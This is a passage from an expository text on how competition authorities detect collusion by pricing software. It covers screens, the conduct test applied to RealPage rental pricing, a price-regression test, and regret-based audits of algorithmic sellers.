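Competition authorities cannot study every market in this much detail, but they can use a screen, a statistical filter that picks out markets where prices move as they might under a cartel. Two common signs are unusually stable prices and a sudden change in how prices move.

Stable prices might indicate collusion. In the example market, if the marginal cost rises or falls by 0.10, competing sellers change their prices by about 0.09, while sellers maximising joint profit change theirs by only about 0.03. However, prices can be stable for other reasons. The two Sunday retailers in Brown and MacKay's data changed the prices of only about 2% of their products on an average day, apparently because of how their systems worked.

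A screen that treats stable prices as a sign of collusion could also miss markets where software keeps the average price high. Some of the simulated sellers described earlier settled into price cycles, and resetting strategies on Amazon produce cycles too. Chen and colleagues found that the lowest prices for products with algorithmic sellers were much more volatile than those for other products.

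Structural breaks have the opposite problem of being too common. Economists had used the break test in cartel research before Assad and colleagues applied it to pricing software. A break in margins or pricing behaviour may mark the start or end of a cartel, but it may also follow a new tax, a change of supplier or a new manager. In the German data, 13,133 stations (82%) had a statistically significant break in at least one of the three measures. Requiring two breaks close together reduced the number to 3,323, but even those stations had only changed how they set prices, and as far as anyone knows, most had not raised their margins by colluding.

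Even an accurate screen produces many false alarms if cartels are rare. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 markets, of which 20 contain a cartel. If the screen catches 80% of the cartels and wrongly flags 10% of the other markets, it will flag 16 markets that contain a cartel and 98 that don't, so only about one in seven flagged markets will contain a cartel. The authority could reduce false alarms by checking whether costs explain the pattern, or whether similar firms without local rivals show it too.

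Pricing software also makes it less clear what counts as a false alarm. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Marty and Warin (2025) warn that authorities may suspect collusion when programs have adapted independently, and may fail to punish collusive outcomes because there was no formal agreement.

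## Testing whose profits an algorithm maximises: rental housing

Many US landlords set rents with software, and its main supplier is RealPage, which settled an antitrust case with the US Department of Justice in November 2025. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) tests whose profits those rents maximise. It uses a conduct test, which compares models of conduct by the costs they imply. A before-and-after comparison can show that prices rose when firms adopted software, but not whose profits the new prices maximise.

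Rental housing suits this method because landlords report occupancy as well as rents.

### Two products and 37,000 buildings

RealPage's YieldStar and Rainmaker's Lease Rent Options (LRO) dominated the market during the study period, with roughly equal shares until RealPage bought LRO in December 2017. Both products recommend a rent for each type of apartment, and managers reportedly accept RealPage's recommendations 80–90% of the time.

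The rent data come from Moody's and cover yearly asking rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, they included 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. Calder-Wang and Kim compiled their own list of the software's users from archived conference surveys, suppliers' press releases and social media. By 2019, users included all 20 of the largest management companies and managed 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments. RealPage's own disclosures provide a check that the German petrol study lacked. They imply about 2.55 million apartments in these areas, close to the 2.42 million on the list.

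The data give only each building's manager in 2019, so if a building changed managers, the study may count it as a user too early. Calder-Wang and Kim argue that this error makes joint pricing harder to detect, because the joint-profit model then predicts high markups for some buildings that were still pricing alone.

### What rents and occupancy show without a model

The software could change rents in two ways. It might detect changes in demand sooner than a manager would, or it might recommend the rents that maximise its users' combined profit. Calder-Wang and Kim worked out what each would look like in the data.

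| | Faster response, recession | Faster response, recovery | Joint pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rents compared with non-users' | Lower | Higher | Same or higher |
| Users' occupancy compared with non-users' | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Users' rents as more neighbours use the software | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Users' occupancy as more neighbours use the software | Fall | Rise | Fall |

The last two rows need some explanation. In a recession, landlords without the software keep their rents too high, and some of their tenants move to buildings that use it. As more landlords adopt the software, each gains fewer of these tenants, so users' rents and occupancy both fall. In a recovery the reverse happens, and both rise. Of the three, only joint pricing moves rents and occupancy in opposite directions as the software spreads.

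In 2009, the worst year of the recession, landlords using the software charged about 4% less than non-users with buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. From 2014 to 2016, they charged 2–3% more and their occupancy was 0.6–0.7 percentage points lower. The low rents of 2009 are good evidence that the software responded faster, since joint pricing would not have produced them. Users' occupancy was also about 0.4 points higher that year, but this is weaker evidence because the difference was not statistically significant under the study's preferred method. The higher rents of the recovery are consistent with both faster responses and joint pricing, so they provide little evidence of which occurred.

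Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area. An increase from 0 to 100% in the share of a neighbourhood's apartments using YieldStar was associated with rents about 4% higher and occupancy 4 percentage points lower in the buildings that used it. For LRO, rents were about 7% higher and occupancy 5.6 points lower. The share of apartments using one product had no significant effect on buildings that used the other. When they compared only buildings in the same submarket, a smaller area, YieldStar's effect on rents halved to 2% and was no longer significant, but its effect on occupancy remained.

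Strong demand would raise both rents and occupancy, so it cannot easily explain this pattern, but higher costs could. If wages or repairs cost more where the software was common, rents there would be higher and more apartments would stand empty, however the landlords behaved. The researchers turned to a conduct test to resolve this ambiguity between cost and conduct, which comes from the theory of prices.

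### The pricing condition

When a landlord raises the rent, some of the tenants who leave move into buildings that use the same software. A landlord that maximises its own profit ignores the rent those tenants pay there, while landlords that maximise joint profit count it in full.

Calder-Wang and Kim write τ (tau) for the weight that a landlord puts on fellow users' profits. Each landlord then maximises

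own profit + τ × profits of other landlords using the same software.

A τ of 0 means own-profit maximisation, and a τ of 1 means that users of the same software maximise their joint profit. If all users have the same markup, the best rent satisfies

rent − marginal cost = (rent / elasticity) / (1 − τ × d).

Here the elasticity is the percentage of tenants the building loses when it raises the rent by 1%, and d is the share of departing tenants who move to another building that uses the algorithm. The paper's full version allows for owners with several buildings and for markups that differ.

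The paper's estimates show roughly how much the two models differ. In 2019 the average rent in the test was $1,798, and a typical building had an elasticity of about 3.26. About 21% of departing tenants moved to another apartment in the data, and the rest found other rented homes. If fellow users own a fifth of those apartments, d is about 4%. The markup is then $552 under own-profit maximisation and $576 under joint-profit maximisation, and the implied marginal costs are $1,246 and $1,222. The test therefore has to detect a difference of about $24 a month on a rent of nearly $1,800.

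### The four steps of the test

The structural part of the study, which relies on an explicit model of renters and landlords, covers ten cities from 2009 to 2019: Atlanta, Charlotte, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Minneapolis, Portland, San Diego, Seattle and Washington, DC. The test has four steps:

1. Estimate renters' demand.
2. Calculate each building's markup under each model of conduct.
3. Subtract the markup from the rent to get the marginal cost that the model implies.
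4. Check which model's implied costs are unrelated to the instruments.

In the demand model, each household chooses among the types of apartment in its part of the city, such as two-bedroom apartments in a particular building, or rents somewhere outside the data. Its choice depends on the rent, the number of bedrooms, the building's age and class, and a quality that the researchers cannot observe. The researchers also used census data on which kinds of household live in which kinds of apartment. In the estimates, richer households were less sensitive to rent, and larger households valued bedrooms more.

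The estimates show why joint pricing could be profitable. If one building alone raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 3.3% of its tenants, but if every building in the data raises its rent by 1%, together they lose only about 1.3% of their tenants.

In the second and third steps, the researchers do not need to know how landlords without the software set their rents. The software makes no recommendations to those landlords, so the researchers can solve the users' pricing conditions separately. This is useful because non-users seem to have priced badly. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that non-users' markups were 49% above the most profitable level in 2009–2011 and 29% below it in 2016–2019, consistent with the slow reactions described above.

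The fourth step depends on the instruments, which measure how many close substitutes a building has nearby, judged by bedrooms, age and class. A building with many close substitutes has to keep its markup low, but the number of bedrooms in nearby buildings should not affect its own running costs. The researchers let the usual cost differ by apartment type and rise as the building fills up. They then test only the part of the cost that these two factors don't explain.

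The instruments could still be related to costs. Developers put up new buildings in booming cities, and a boom may also raise the wages of cleaners and repair workers. Nearby competition and costs would then rise together, and someone running the test could mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

### Results

For each model, the researchers measured how strongly the unexplained costs were related to the instruments. The test statistic is the difference between the two measures divided by its standard error. A value above 1.96 means the joint-profit model fits significantly better at the usual 5% level, and a value below −1.96 means the own-profit model does.

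For the period before the merger, the paper's text gives statistics of 2.93 for users of RealPage's product and 2.67 for users of LRO, but its results table gives 2.82 and 2.21. All four are above the threshold. The table below uses the values from the results table, and its first three columns each compare own-profit maximisation with a different weight on fellow users' profits.

| Landlords tested | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 1, grouping buildings by manager |
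|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage users, 2009–2017 | 3.39 | 3.13 | 2.82 | 2.21 |
| LRO users, 2009–2017 | 2.97 | 2.71 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Users of both after the merger, 2018–2019 | 3.85 | 2.96 | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| Users of one product with users of the other, 2009–2017 | 1.92 | 1.50 | 0.46 | – |

A management company that runs several buildings for different owners may price them together without any help from software. To account for this innocent explanation, the researchers repeated the test with all of a company's buildings treated as a single seller (last column), and the results for the years before the merger remained significant. Management companies are also small compared with the software suppliers. On the Herfindahl index of market concentration, where a monopoly scores 10,000, Seattle scores 61 if the sellers are building owners, 287 if they are management companies, and 2,796 if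 all users of the same software count as one seller.

After the merger, the statistic for full joint-profit maximisation was 1.48, which is not significant. Smaller weights still fit significantly better than own-profit maximisation. This pattern fits two products that had a common owner but continued to run separately, as RealPage says they did. But the period covers only two years, so the test may have had too little data to detect full coordination.

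Calder-Wang and Kim also found no significant evidence that users of the two products priced jointly with each other before the merger. They conclude that coordination was contained within each product. However, every statistic in that comparison was positive, and one, at 1.92, was just short of the significance threshold, so it is safer to treat the result as inconclusive than as evidence of competition between the two groups.

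### What joint pricing would have cost renters

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint-profit maximisation raised users' markups by an average of $25 a month per apartment in 2019. The increase varied widely between places, from less than $9 in a quarter of cases to more than $37 in another quarter. With about 4.2 million apartments using the software nationwide, they put the total at about $105 million a month, or $1.5 billion a year. The monthly total is consistent with the average increase, but it implies an annual total of about $1.3 billion, not $1.5 billion.

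The researchers consider their estimate a lower bound, because other landlords can also charge more when users of the software do. However, the estimate extrapolates from ten cities to the whole country. It is also the difference between two models' markups, so it depends on the joint-profit model being correct.

In slides for a US Federal Trade Commission conference, Calder-Wang and Kim give a higher figure for the effect, $53 a month. According to the paper, that is what the difference would have been in 2019 if the merged company had coordinated all users of both products. The rough calculation above gives a similar figure, about $51, if fellow users own two-fifths of the other apartments instead of one-fifth. However, $25 is better supported, because the test did not establish full coordination after the merger.

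### How reliable are conduct tests?

Any model of demand is partly wrong, so the costs it implies will be wrong too. A test can still pick the better model, and the example market shows why. In the earlier case, a third seller enters and the sellers maximise joint profit at a cost of 1.

| Implied cost | Two sellers, price 1.925 | Three sellers, price 2.000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint profit, demand known exactly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
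| Own profit, demand known exactly | 1.531 | 1.667 | +0.135 |
| Joint profit, demand misjudged | 0.815 | 0.800 | −0.015 |
| Own profit, demand misjudged | 1.453 | 1.600 | +0.147 |

In the last two rows, the economist believes that the substitution parameter is 0.30 when it is really 0.25. Neither model passes exactly, and with enough data, a test that judged each model separately would reject both. A test that compared them would still favour the joint-profit model, because its implied cost changes by only a tenth as much. Duarte and colleagues recommend comparative tests for this reason, and Calder-Wang and Kim used one. They liken the comparative test to the legal standard of preponderance of the evidence, and the other to proof beyond reasonable doubt. However, one model will always fit better in a comparative test, even when neither is close to the truth.

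Weak instruments, which barely move the models' predicted markups, are a more serious problem. Duarte and colleagues found that with two to nine weak instruments, false positives are rare, and the main danger is that the test misses a real difference. With a single weak instrument, the test can also find differences that do not exist. In one of their simulations with weak instruments, a test designed to be wrong 5% of the time was wrong about 15% of the time. They provide a diagnostic statistic for detecting both problems.

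This matters for the rental study because its method combines all the instruments into a single prediction of how far the two models' markups differ. Duarte and colleagues advise testing each source of variation separately, since combining them can hide that they support different models. The rental study reports that its instruments predict rents strongly, with an F-statistic of 168 in the demand estimation. But an instrument can predict rents well and still do little to distinguish two models whose markups are $25 apart.

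The standard errors are also imprecise, because the researchers calculated them by redrawing the management companies at random only 50 times. With so few draws, a standard error is typically off by about 10%, enough to lower the LRO statistic from 2.21 to about 2.0. The RealPage result clears the significance threshold by a wider margin.

The best way to check a conduct test is to apply it to an industry where the true costs are known. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin did this in 1998 for American sugar refining around 1900. Refiners turned raw sugar into refined sugar by a simple process with a nearly fixed yield, so the economists could calculate marginal cost directly and compare it with what the standard methods inferred from prices. The methods slightly understated the refiners' market power but came reasonably close. This is encouraging for the rental test, but that test compares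 two models instead of estimating a conduct parameter, and apartments are not a uniform product like sugar.

### A test that skips the demand model

*A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (Hong, Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes a test that does not require estimating demand, which takes detailed data and many assumptions. When a company sells several products, the price of each depends on the features of the others, because the company does not want them to take each other's customers. If two companies maximise joint profit, each treats the other's products like its own when setting prices. An economist can therefore run two regressions to predict a company's prices. The first uses the features of the company's own other products, and the second adds the features of its suspected partner's products. If the second predicts prices better, that is evidence of collusion.

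Hong and colleagues tested this method on simulated markets with six firms, four of them under suspicion. The features of the wider group were the stronger predictor of prices in more than 99% of datasets when the four maximised joint profit, and in at most 4% when they competed. The results were less clear for partial collusion. When each firm gave its partners' profits half the weight of its own, the wider group was the stronger predictor in 60% of datasets under one model of demand and 15% under another.

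They also applied the test to two South Korean markets. It indicated that car brands with the same parent company priced jointly, as expected, and that instant noodle makers did not collude in the 2010s. The country's competition authority had long suspected the noodle makers of collusion, but court rulings are consistent with the test's result.

Hong and colleagues present their test as a first check before a full conduct test. It would be a poor fit for rental housing because it assumes that supplying one more unit costs the same however many the firm already supplies, whereas an apartment building has no more units to rent once it is full.

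### When the building is full

Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol, academics who also consult, have objected to the rental study on the grounds that capacity is fixed. A manufacturer can usually make more of a product when demand rises, but a landlord cannot add apartments within a month.

At a rent of $1,798 and the elasticity of 1.3 for all buildings together, one more tenant adds about $415 a month to the buildings' combined revenue, after allowing for the lower rent needed to attract that tenant. If cleaning, repairs and wear for that tenant cost less than $415 a month, even a cartel of every building in the data would want its apartments full, and so would each landlord acting alone. Both models of conduct then predict the same rent, the one at which the apartments just fill, so no test can distinguish them.

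In that case, the implied costs of $1,222 and $1,246 would be mostly scarcity value, which is the value of the chance to let the apartment to someone else. Scarcity value changes with demand and nearby competition, so it could be related to the instruments under either model, which would violate the assumption the test relies on.

Calder-Wang and Kim's model partly accounts for scarcity. They assume that marginal cost is nearly flat until a building is close to full and then rises steeply, so the implied cost can include some scarcity value. This works when occupancy is a good guide to scarcity. It works less well for a building that is full in both a good year and a very good one, because the model assigns the same scarcity value to both years.

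A different reply comes from the neighbourhood results, in which occupancy fell as more neighbours adopted the software. It should not have fallen if landlords simply charged whatever rent filled their buildings. But those results also raise the question of how joint pricing could have been profitable. At users' average occupancy of 91.6%, the higher rents and the lost tenants almost cancel out. If use of the product went from none to universal, revenue would fall by about 0.4% for YieldStar buildings and rise by about 0.8% for LRO buildings. On these rough figures, joint pricing would have raised YieldStar users' profits only if an empty apartment saved the landlord a good deal of money. Independent records of what tenants cost landlords would help to settle both questions.

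### Time and shared information

The rental test uses a static model, in which landlords set the best rents for current conditions and do not plan ahead. Airlines and hotels do plan ahead, because an empty seat or room loses all its value on a fixed date and the highest-paying customers often book last. Calder-Wang and Kim argue that neither factor matters much for apartments. Leases usually run for a year or more, so a few empty days waste only a small part of an apartment's value. They warn against using the test in markets where timing is central.

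That defence does not apply to sellers that punish price cuts, as the simulated ones did. Corts showed that static methods can badly misjudge such conduct. The range of weights in the rental test helps a little because it allows for partial coordination, but yearly rents are too coarse to show whether one building's software reacted to another's price cut.

Shared information could also raise rents. A landlord that sees only its own enquiries has to guess whether demand is strong across the city. If software combines data from many landlords, they will all raise rents when demand is strong, even if each considers only its own profit. The conduct test assumes that landlords already know the demand they face, so it treats any forecasting mistakes as part of their costs. If sharing data reduces these mistakes most where many close competitors use the same software, implied costs could be related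 to the instruments even though every landlord is maximising its own profit.

Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) have begun to address this problem in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. Since outsiders cannot know what each landlord knew, their method allows for every possibility. It uses a concept from game theory called Bayes correlated equilibrium, in which each firm chooses the best price for its own profit given what it knows, whatever that is. The method also uses the fact that a forecast based on partial information varies less than the thing it forecasts.

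Calder-Wang and colleagues use these conditions to calculate the range of marginal costs that could explain the observed rents without collusion. If landlords' true costs lie within that range, better information could account for the rents. If the costs in that range are implausible, better information is not enough to explain the rents, and there must be another factor, such as the threat of punishment for cutting them. Because this method makes so few assumptions, it gives a range of answers rather than the single answer the conduct test gives, and a regulator still has to judge which costs are plausible.

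According to the Justice Department's complaint, LRO did not need the same type or quantity of rivals' private data as YieldStar, yet the joint-profit model fit better for LRO's users too. If that result is sound, pooling private data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could still account for part of the effect among YieldStar's users.

### What the code maximises

Even if users' rents are consistent with joint-profit maximisation, that may not be the software's objective. Calder-Wang and Kim state that their test cannot show how coordinated prices arose or whether anyone broke the law, and in their conference slides they describe the findings as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

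They list several ways it could have happened. A programmer could have written the code to maximise joint profit. Learning algorithms could have learned to coordinate without being programmed to, as in the simulations. The software could also have been designed to maximise each landlord's own profit but used a poor estimate of demand, the "collusion by mistake" described earlier.

In the rough calculation above, the joint-profit markup was $576 on a rent of $1,798. A program that maximised each landlord's own profit would choose the same markup if it made the small mistake of estimating the building's elasticity at 3.12 instead of 3.26. RealPage has said that its software uses combined, anonymised rent data from many sources to help estimate how sensitive tenants are to price. If many buildings in those data raised their rents at the same time, the software would have underestimated how many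 tenants a single building would lose by raising its rent alone.

The conduct test can rule out the simplest version of this mistake, an error of the same size everywhere. The test relies on whether markups are higher where fellow users are close competitors, and a uniform error would not create that difference. But an error caused by neighbouring buildings raising rents together would be largest where the software was most common, and could look much like joint pricing.

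The supplier's incentives also leave it unclear whose profits the algorithm maximises. Harrington has argued that an outside developer should recommend competitive prices, because landlords have little reason to buy software that makes them charge more than would maximise their own profits. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that a supplier might keep its existing customers more easily if its recommendations bring in more money as its customer base grows.

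An authority with legal powers to obtain the software could examine it directly to see whose profits it maximises. It would mainly need to establish whether the elasticity the program uses to calculate rents measures how tenants respond when one building changes its price, or how they respond when all the buildings using the program do.

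## Testing whether an algorithm responded well to its market

The conduct test on rents assumes that landlords using the software have already found the best rents for their conditions, under one model of conduct or the other. That assumption fails if the software is still learning. A weaker assumption is that, over some weeks or months, a seller learned well enough that no simple change to its prices would have earned it much more. An outsider with the right records can use this weaker assumption to infer the seller's costs, or can test whether it is true.

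### From equilibrium to regret

A seller's external regret is the average profit per period that the best fixed price in hindsight would have earned, minus the average profit the seller earned. The calculation keeps rivals' prices as they were. External regret is zero for a seller in a competitive equilibrium. It is usually positive while a seller is still learning, but a good learning method drives it towards zero.

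*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) calls having no regret a lower bound on rationality, because a fully rational seller, which always makes its best response, also has no regret. Simple programs can achieve low regret without knowing anything about demand or rivals. One of them, exponential weights, is more likely to choose prices that would have earned more so far. If profits lie between 0 and 1 and the seller can see after each period what each of 15 prices would have earned, its expected regret after 10,000 periods is at most 0.033 per period, however its rivals behave.

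A regulator that doesn't know the seller's cost cannot calculate its regret, but it can work out which costs go with which regrets. The gain from switching to another fixed price is

gain = change in revenue − marginal cost × change in sales,

and the seller's regret is at least as large as every such gain. Suppose both sellers in the example market have charged 1.925 throughout, and the regulator knows the demand formula.

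| Alternative fixed price | Change in revenue | Change in sales | Costs consistent with no regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.66 | +0.3331 | +0.2589 | At least 1.29 |
| 1.90 | +0.0355 | +0.0235 | At least 1.51 |
| 2.00 | −0.1053 | −0.0663 | At most 1.59 |

Each alternative price gives one linear constraint on two unknowns, the cost and the regret. On a chart with cost on the horizontal axis and regret on the vertical, each constraint is a straight line that rules out every point below it. The remaining points form the rationalizable set, all the pairs of cost and regret that are consistent with the data.

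With more alternative prices, the costs consistent with no regret narrow to about 1.53, the figure the own-profit model gave earlier. The set also contains a cost of 1 with a regret of 0.074. The regulator still cannot tell high costs from joint pricing, but it now knows that if the sellers priced jointly and the true cost is 1, each passed up a gain equal to more than a fifth of its profit.

### Inferring what a click is worth

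Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, introduced the rationalizable set to study advertisers that bid for space beside search results. The unknown in that market is the value of a click to the advertiser. For each alternative bid, the constraint is

value × change in clicks ≤ change in payment + regret.

A bid that would have brought more clicks puts an upper limit on the advertiser's value per click, and a bid that would have brought fewer puts a lower limit on it. If the advertiser's bids varied, there may be no value that satisfies all these limits at zero regret, in which case the set of possible value and regret pairs includes only positive regrets. Nekipelov and colleagues take as their best guess the value that minimizes regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

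Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, over one week. These advertisers changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, so they were probably using software. For about 30% of the ads, the bids had almost no regret under some assumed value of a click. For the rest, the smallest regret under any assumed value was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the software was still learning. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the estimated value of a click.

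Microsoft knew the auction rules and every bid, so the researchers could calculate what any other bid would have won. But nobody outside the advertisers' firms knew what a click was worth to them, so the researchers could not check the estimates.

### Checking the estimates against true values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, had data that allowed such a check. In an earlier experiment, 120 people played advertisers in groups of five, with one auction per second for 25 minutes. The experimenters assigned each player a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Half the groups used an auction in which bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. The other half used the kind common on search engines, in which bidders do better by bidding below their true value.

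Nisan and Noti used only the bids from the second half of each game and chose the value that minimised each player's regret. They compared the results with those of standard methods, which assume equilibrium.

| Method | Typical error, truthful auction | Typical error, search-engine auction |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest regret | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| Average bid | 23.4% | – |
| Best response to the average market | – | 28.9% |
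| Equilibrium of each auction | – | 30.6% |

The regret method made a weaker assumption than the other methods and did at least as well, although only its advantage over the last method was statistically significant. The players never settled into an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often as the game went on.

Players varied widely around these averages. Those with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest value lost more than half. Low-value players should mostly have accepted the worst positions, but they kept overbidding to win better ones. Under the regret method, this overbidding made clicks look more valuable to them than they were. In the search-engine auction, the method's estimate of the lowest value averaged 137% of the true figure. In the truthful auction, its typical error was about 40% for the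 lowest value and 13% for the highest.

The participants were people, and software may make different mistakes. But because Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, the experiment shows clearly that a decision-maker's errors can pass into the estimate of its objective. The errors also had a consistent direction, so data from more auctions would not have averaged them out. A rough correction made the estimates significantly more accurate. Instead of choosing the single value with the smallest regret, Nisan and Noti averaged all possible values, giving more weight to those with less regret.

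### Bids for public contracts

A regulator can also test whether there is any cost at which a firm's bids would be a good response to its market. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Sylvain Chassang, Kei Kawai, Jun Nakabayashi and Juan Ortner, 2022) presents a test of this kind and applies it to real bids. In a procurement auction, firms compete to supply something and the lowest bid usually wins.

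According to Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, the test checks whether the firms could have held any beliefs that would make their bids competitive. They explain that because the test allows a firm's cost to differ from one contract to the next, it uses only one kind of alternative, in which the firm changes all its bids by the same proportion.

Suppose a firm's winning bids over hundreds of auctions are always at least 3% below the next-lowest bid. If the firm had bid 2% more every time, it would have won the same contracts for more money, whatever each contract cost to fulfil. No set of costs can therefore explain these bids if the firm was bidding for itself alone.

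This test works in an auction because the investigator has every firm's bids and knows how the auction picks a winner. In an online market, no published rule determines which product a customer buys. An auditor can learn from one seller's records what its customers would have done at another price only if the seller has tried other prices.

### An audit of the seller's own log

Hartline and colleagues built their 2024 audit on such experiments. They define a seller as non-collusive if its prices are close to the best response to its market, whatever its rivals do. A seller can therefore pass without its rivals' cooperation, and the auditor doesn't need the rivals' prices. Sellers whose prices move together can all pass if each responds well to what it knows.

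The audit measures calibrated regret instead of external regret. Calibrated regret is what the seller would have gained by consistently replacing each price it used with a better one. For example, it might have charged 0.55 every time it charged 0.60, and 0.25 every time it charged 0.30. The audit has five steps:

1. In each round, the seller's software logs the probability it gave to each possible price, the price it then drew at random, and the resulting sales.
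2. The auditor estimates what the other prices would have sold. If the software gave a price a 5% chance and sold one unit at it, the auditor counts 20 units for that price in that round, and none in rounds when the software charged something else. Over many rounds, the average is correct.
3. For one possible cost, the auditor takes each price the seller used, finds the replacement that would have earned the most in the same rounds, and adds up the gains.
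4. The auditor repeats this for every cost in an allowed range and keeps the cost that gives the lowest regret. This is quick because each gain is linear in the cost.
5. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level of regret, and otherwise fails.

At the chosen level of confidence, a seller whose true regret is at or below the target passes if it has experimented enough. A seller whose regret is at least twice the target at every allowed cost fails. The audit assumes that the seller's cost stays the same and that the software drew its prices from the logged probabilities. Hartline and colleagues say sellers could prove the second assumption with modern cryptography.

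The seller bears the burden of proof. Software that rarely experiments with prices leaves a large margin of error, so it fails the test even if its prices are competitive. Hartline and colleagues reply that anyone can adapt a good pricing program to pass by making it occasionally charge a random price. The simple repricing tools described at the start set each price by a fixed rule, so they would all need this change.

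The audit also needs a great deal of data. Their formula for the number of rounds is

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × highest price / target regret)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, α the accepted chance of error and π the smallest probability with which the seller charges any price. Take a seller with ten possible prices from 0.1 to 1 that charges each at least 0.5% of the time, and an auditor that wants 95% confidence and a target regret of 0.005. The formula gives about 2.7 trillion rounds. If the seller set a new price every second, that would take some 85,000 years.

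More experimentation reduces the number of rounds required but adds to the seller's regret. Suppose this seller has a cost of 0.1, faces a rival that charges 0.55, and charges its best price, 0.50, except when it experiments. In Hartline and colleagues' example market, experimenting reduces its profit by about 0.003 per round. If it experimented twice as often, the formula would require only a quarter as many rounds, but its regret would rise to about 0.007, above the target. The formula describes the worst case, and a sharper analysis might require much less data. The 2025 paper acknowledges the problem and recommends the audit for online markets with very frequent sales.

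### Why a single fixed price is too weak a comparison

That example market also shows why the audit uses calibrated regret. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and Seller 2 a cost of 0.2. Each customer has a separate value for each product, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and buys the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or nothing if neither value exceeds its price. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The sellers could raise their combined profit per customer from 0.27 to 0.29 by colluding at prices of about 0.60 and 0.66.

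Now suppose Seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less, a quarter of the total. It charges them 0.30, its best price for them, and everyone else 0.66. Seller 2 charges everyone 0.66. The table shows what Seller 1 earns and what it would have earned with other prices.

| Seller 1's prices | Profit per customer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value customers, 0.66 for the rest | 0.178 |
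| 0.52 for everyone (the best single price) | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for low-value customers, 0.60 for the rest | 0.191 |
| 0.30 for low-value customers, 0.52 for the rest | 0.197 |

Seller 1 passes a test of external regret, because it could not have earned more by charging any single price throughout. The test misses the money Seller 1 loses by not competing for higher-value customers, because its gains from recognising low-value customers offset that loss. Calibrated regret separates the gain from the loss. Whenever Seller 1 charged 0.66, it could have earned more by charging 0.52, and its calibrated regret is 0.019.

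Seller 1's use of two prices already reveals that it can recognise something about its customers, so the auditor does not need to know what. Seller 1 also cannot easily hide its regret by appearing to have a higher cost. A price of 0.66 would be right at a cost of 0.38, but 0.30 is right only at a cost of 0.10. The most favourable single cost, about 0.29, still leaves a regret of 0.006.

Seller 2 would fail even the weaker test at its true cost, since it could have gained 0.008 by charging everyone 0.57. But the 2025 paper by Hartline and colleagues proves that testing both sellers for external regret would not be enough. They construct a market in which neither seller has private information and both end with almost no external regret, yet both charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds and earn more than they would by competing.

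One of the two sellers in that construction manipulates the other, which uses a common type of learning program that rates each price on its whole record. Hartline explains the weakness with a simpler game. The manipulator plays one way for the first half, so that one of the learner's actions builds up a good record. It then switches, and the learner keeps choosing that action until new losses cancel the old gains. A program that minimises calibrated regret is harder to exploit because it keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it used each action, so it starts with fresh evidence when it changes its action.

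### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 audit requires the seller to give every possible price some chance in every round. A seller may have good reasons not to. For example, it may always charge 2.99 and never 3.00. The refined audit of 2025 removes this requirement by assuming the worst about untried prices. Sales don't rise when the price does, so an untried price could have sold at most as much as the nearest lower price the seller tried, and the auditor assumes that it would have sold exactly that much. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

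For the seller that skips 3.00, this assumption adds at most one cent of regret for each unit sold at 2.99, so the refinement lets a seller leave small gaps between the prices it tries. Larger gaps add more regret, and a seller that never experiments still fails. Suppose Seller 1 in the two-cost market always charges its competitive price of 0.50 and sells to 40% of customers. The auditor must assume that it would also have sold to 40% at 0.95, for a profit of 0.34 instead of 0.16. To pass, the seller has to try some high prices to show that customers leave, and some low prices to show that not everybody buys.

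Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit of this kind can be more lenient without sometimes passing a seller with high regret. They also show that if the seller's pricing changes slowly, an auditor does not need the logged probabilities and can instead count how often each price appeared in a stretch of rounds.

The audit in the 2025 paper is based on the seller's actual behavior rather than on the program that produced it. Suppose a seller's program secretly flips a coin at the start and then runs either a colluding or a competitive strategy. If the coin selects the competitive strategy, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. This is partly a matter of principle, but the paper also proves that nobody could reliably estimate the regret of the program itself from the log of a single run. This seriously limits what a regulator can infer about the program's objective,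 because the log contains no information about the strategy the program did not use.

### How a wide cost range lets sellers pass

The audit judges a seller using whichever plausible cost is most favorable to it, so a seller with high prices can benefit without lying. In the 2025 paper, two Q-learning sellers with no memory of past prices competed in the two-cost market for a million rounds, each programmed with its correct cost. In most of 100 runs, they settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, well above the competitive prices. The audit estimated Seller 1's regret at about 0.012 using its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 using a cost of 0.3. With a regret threshold of 0.006, the auditor would fail Seller 1 if the auditor knew the cost fairly precisely, but would pass it if a cost of 0.3 seemed possible.

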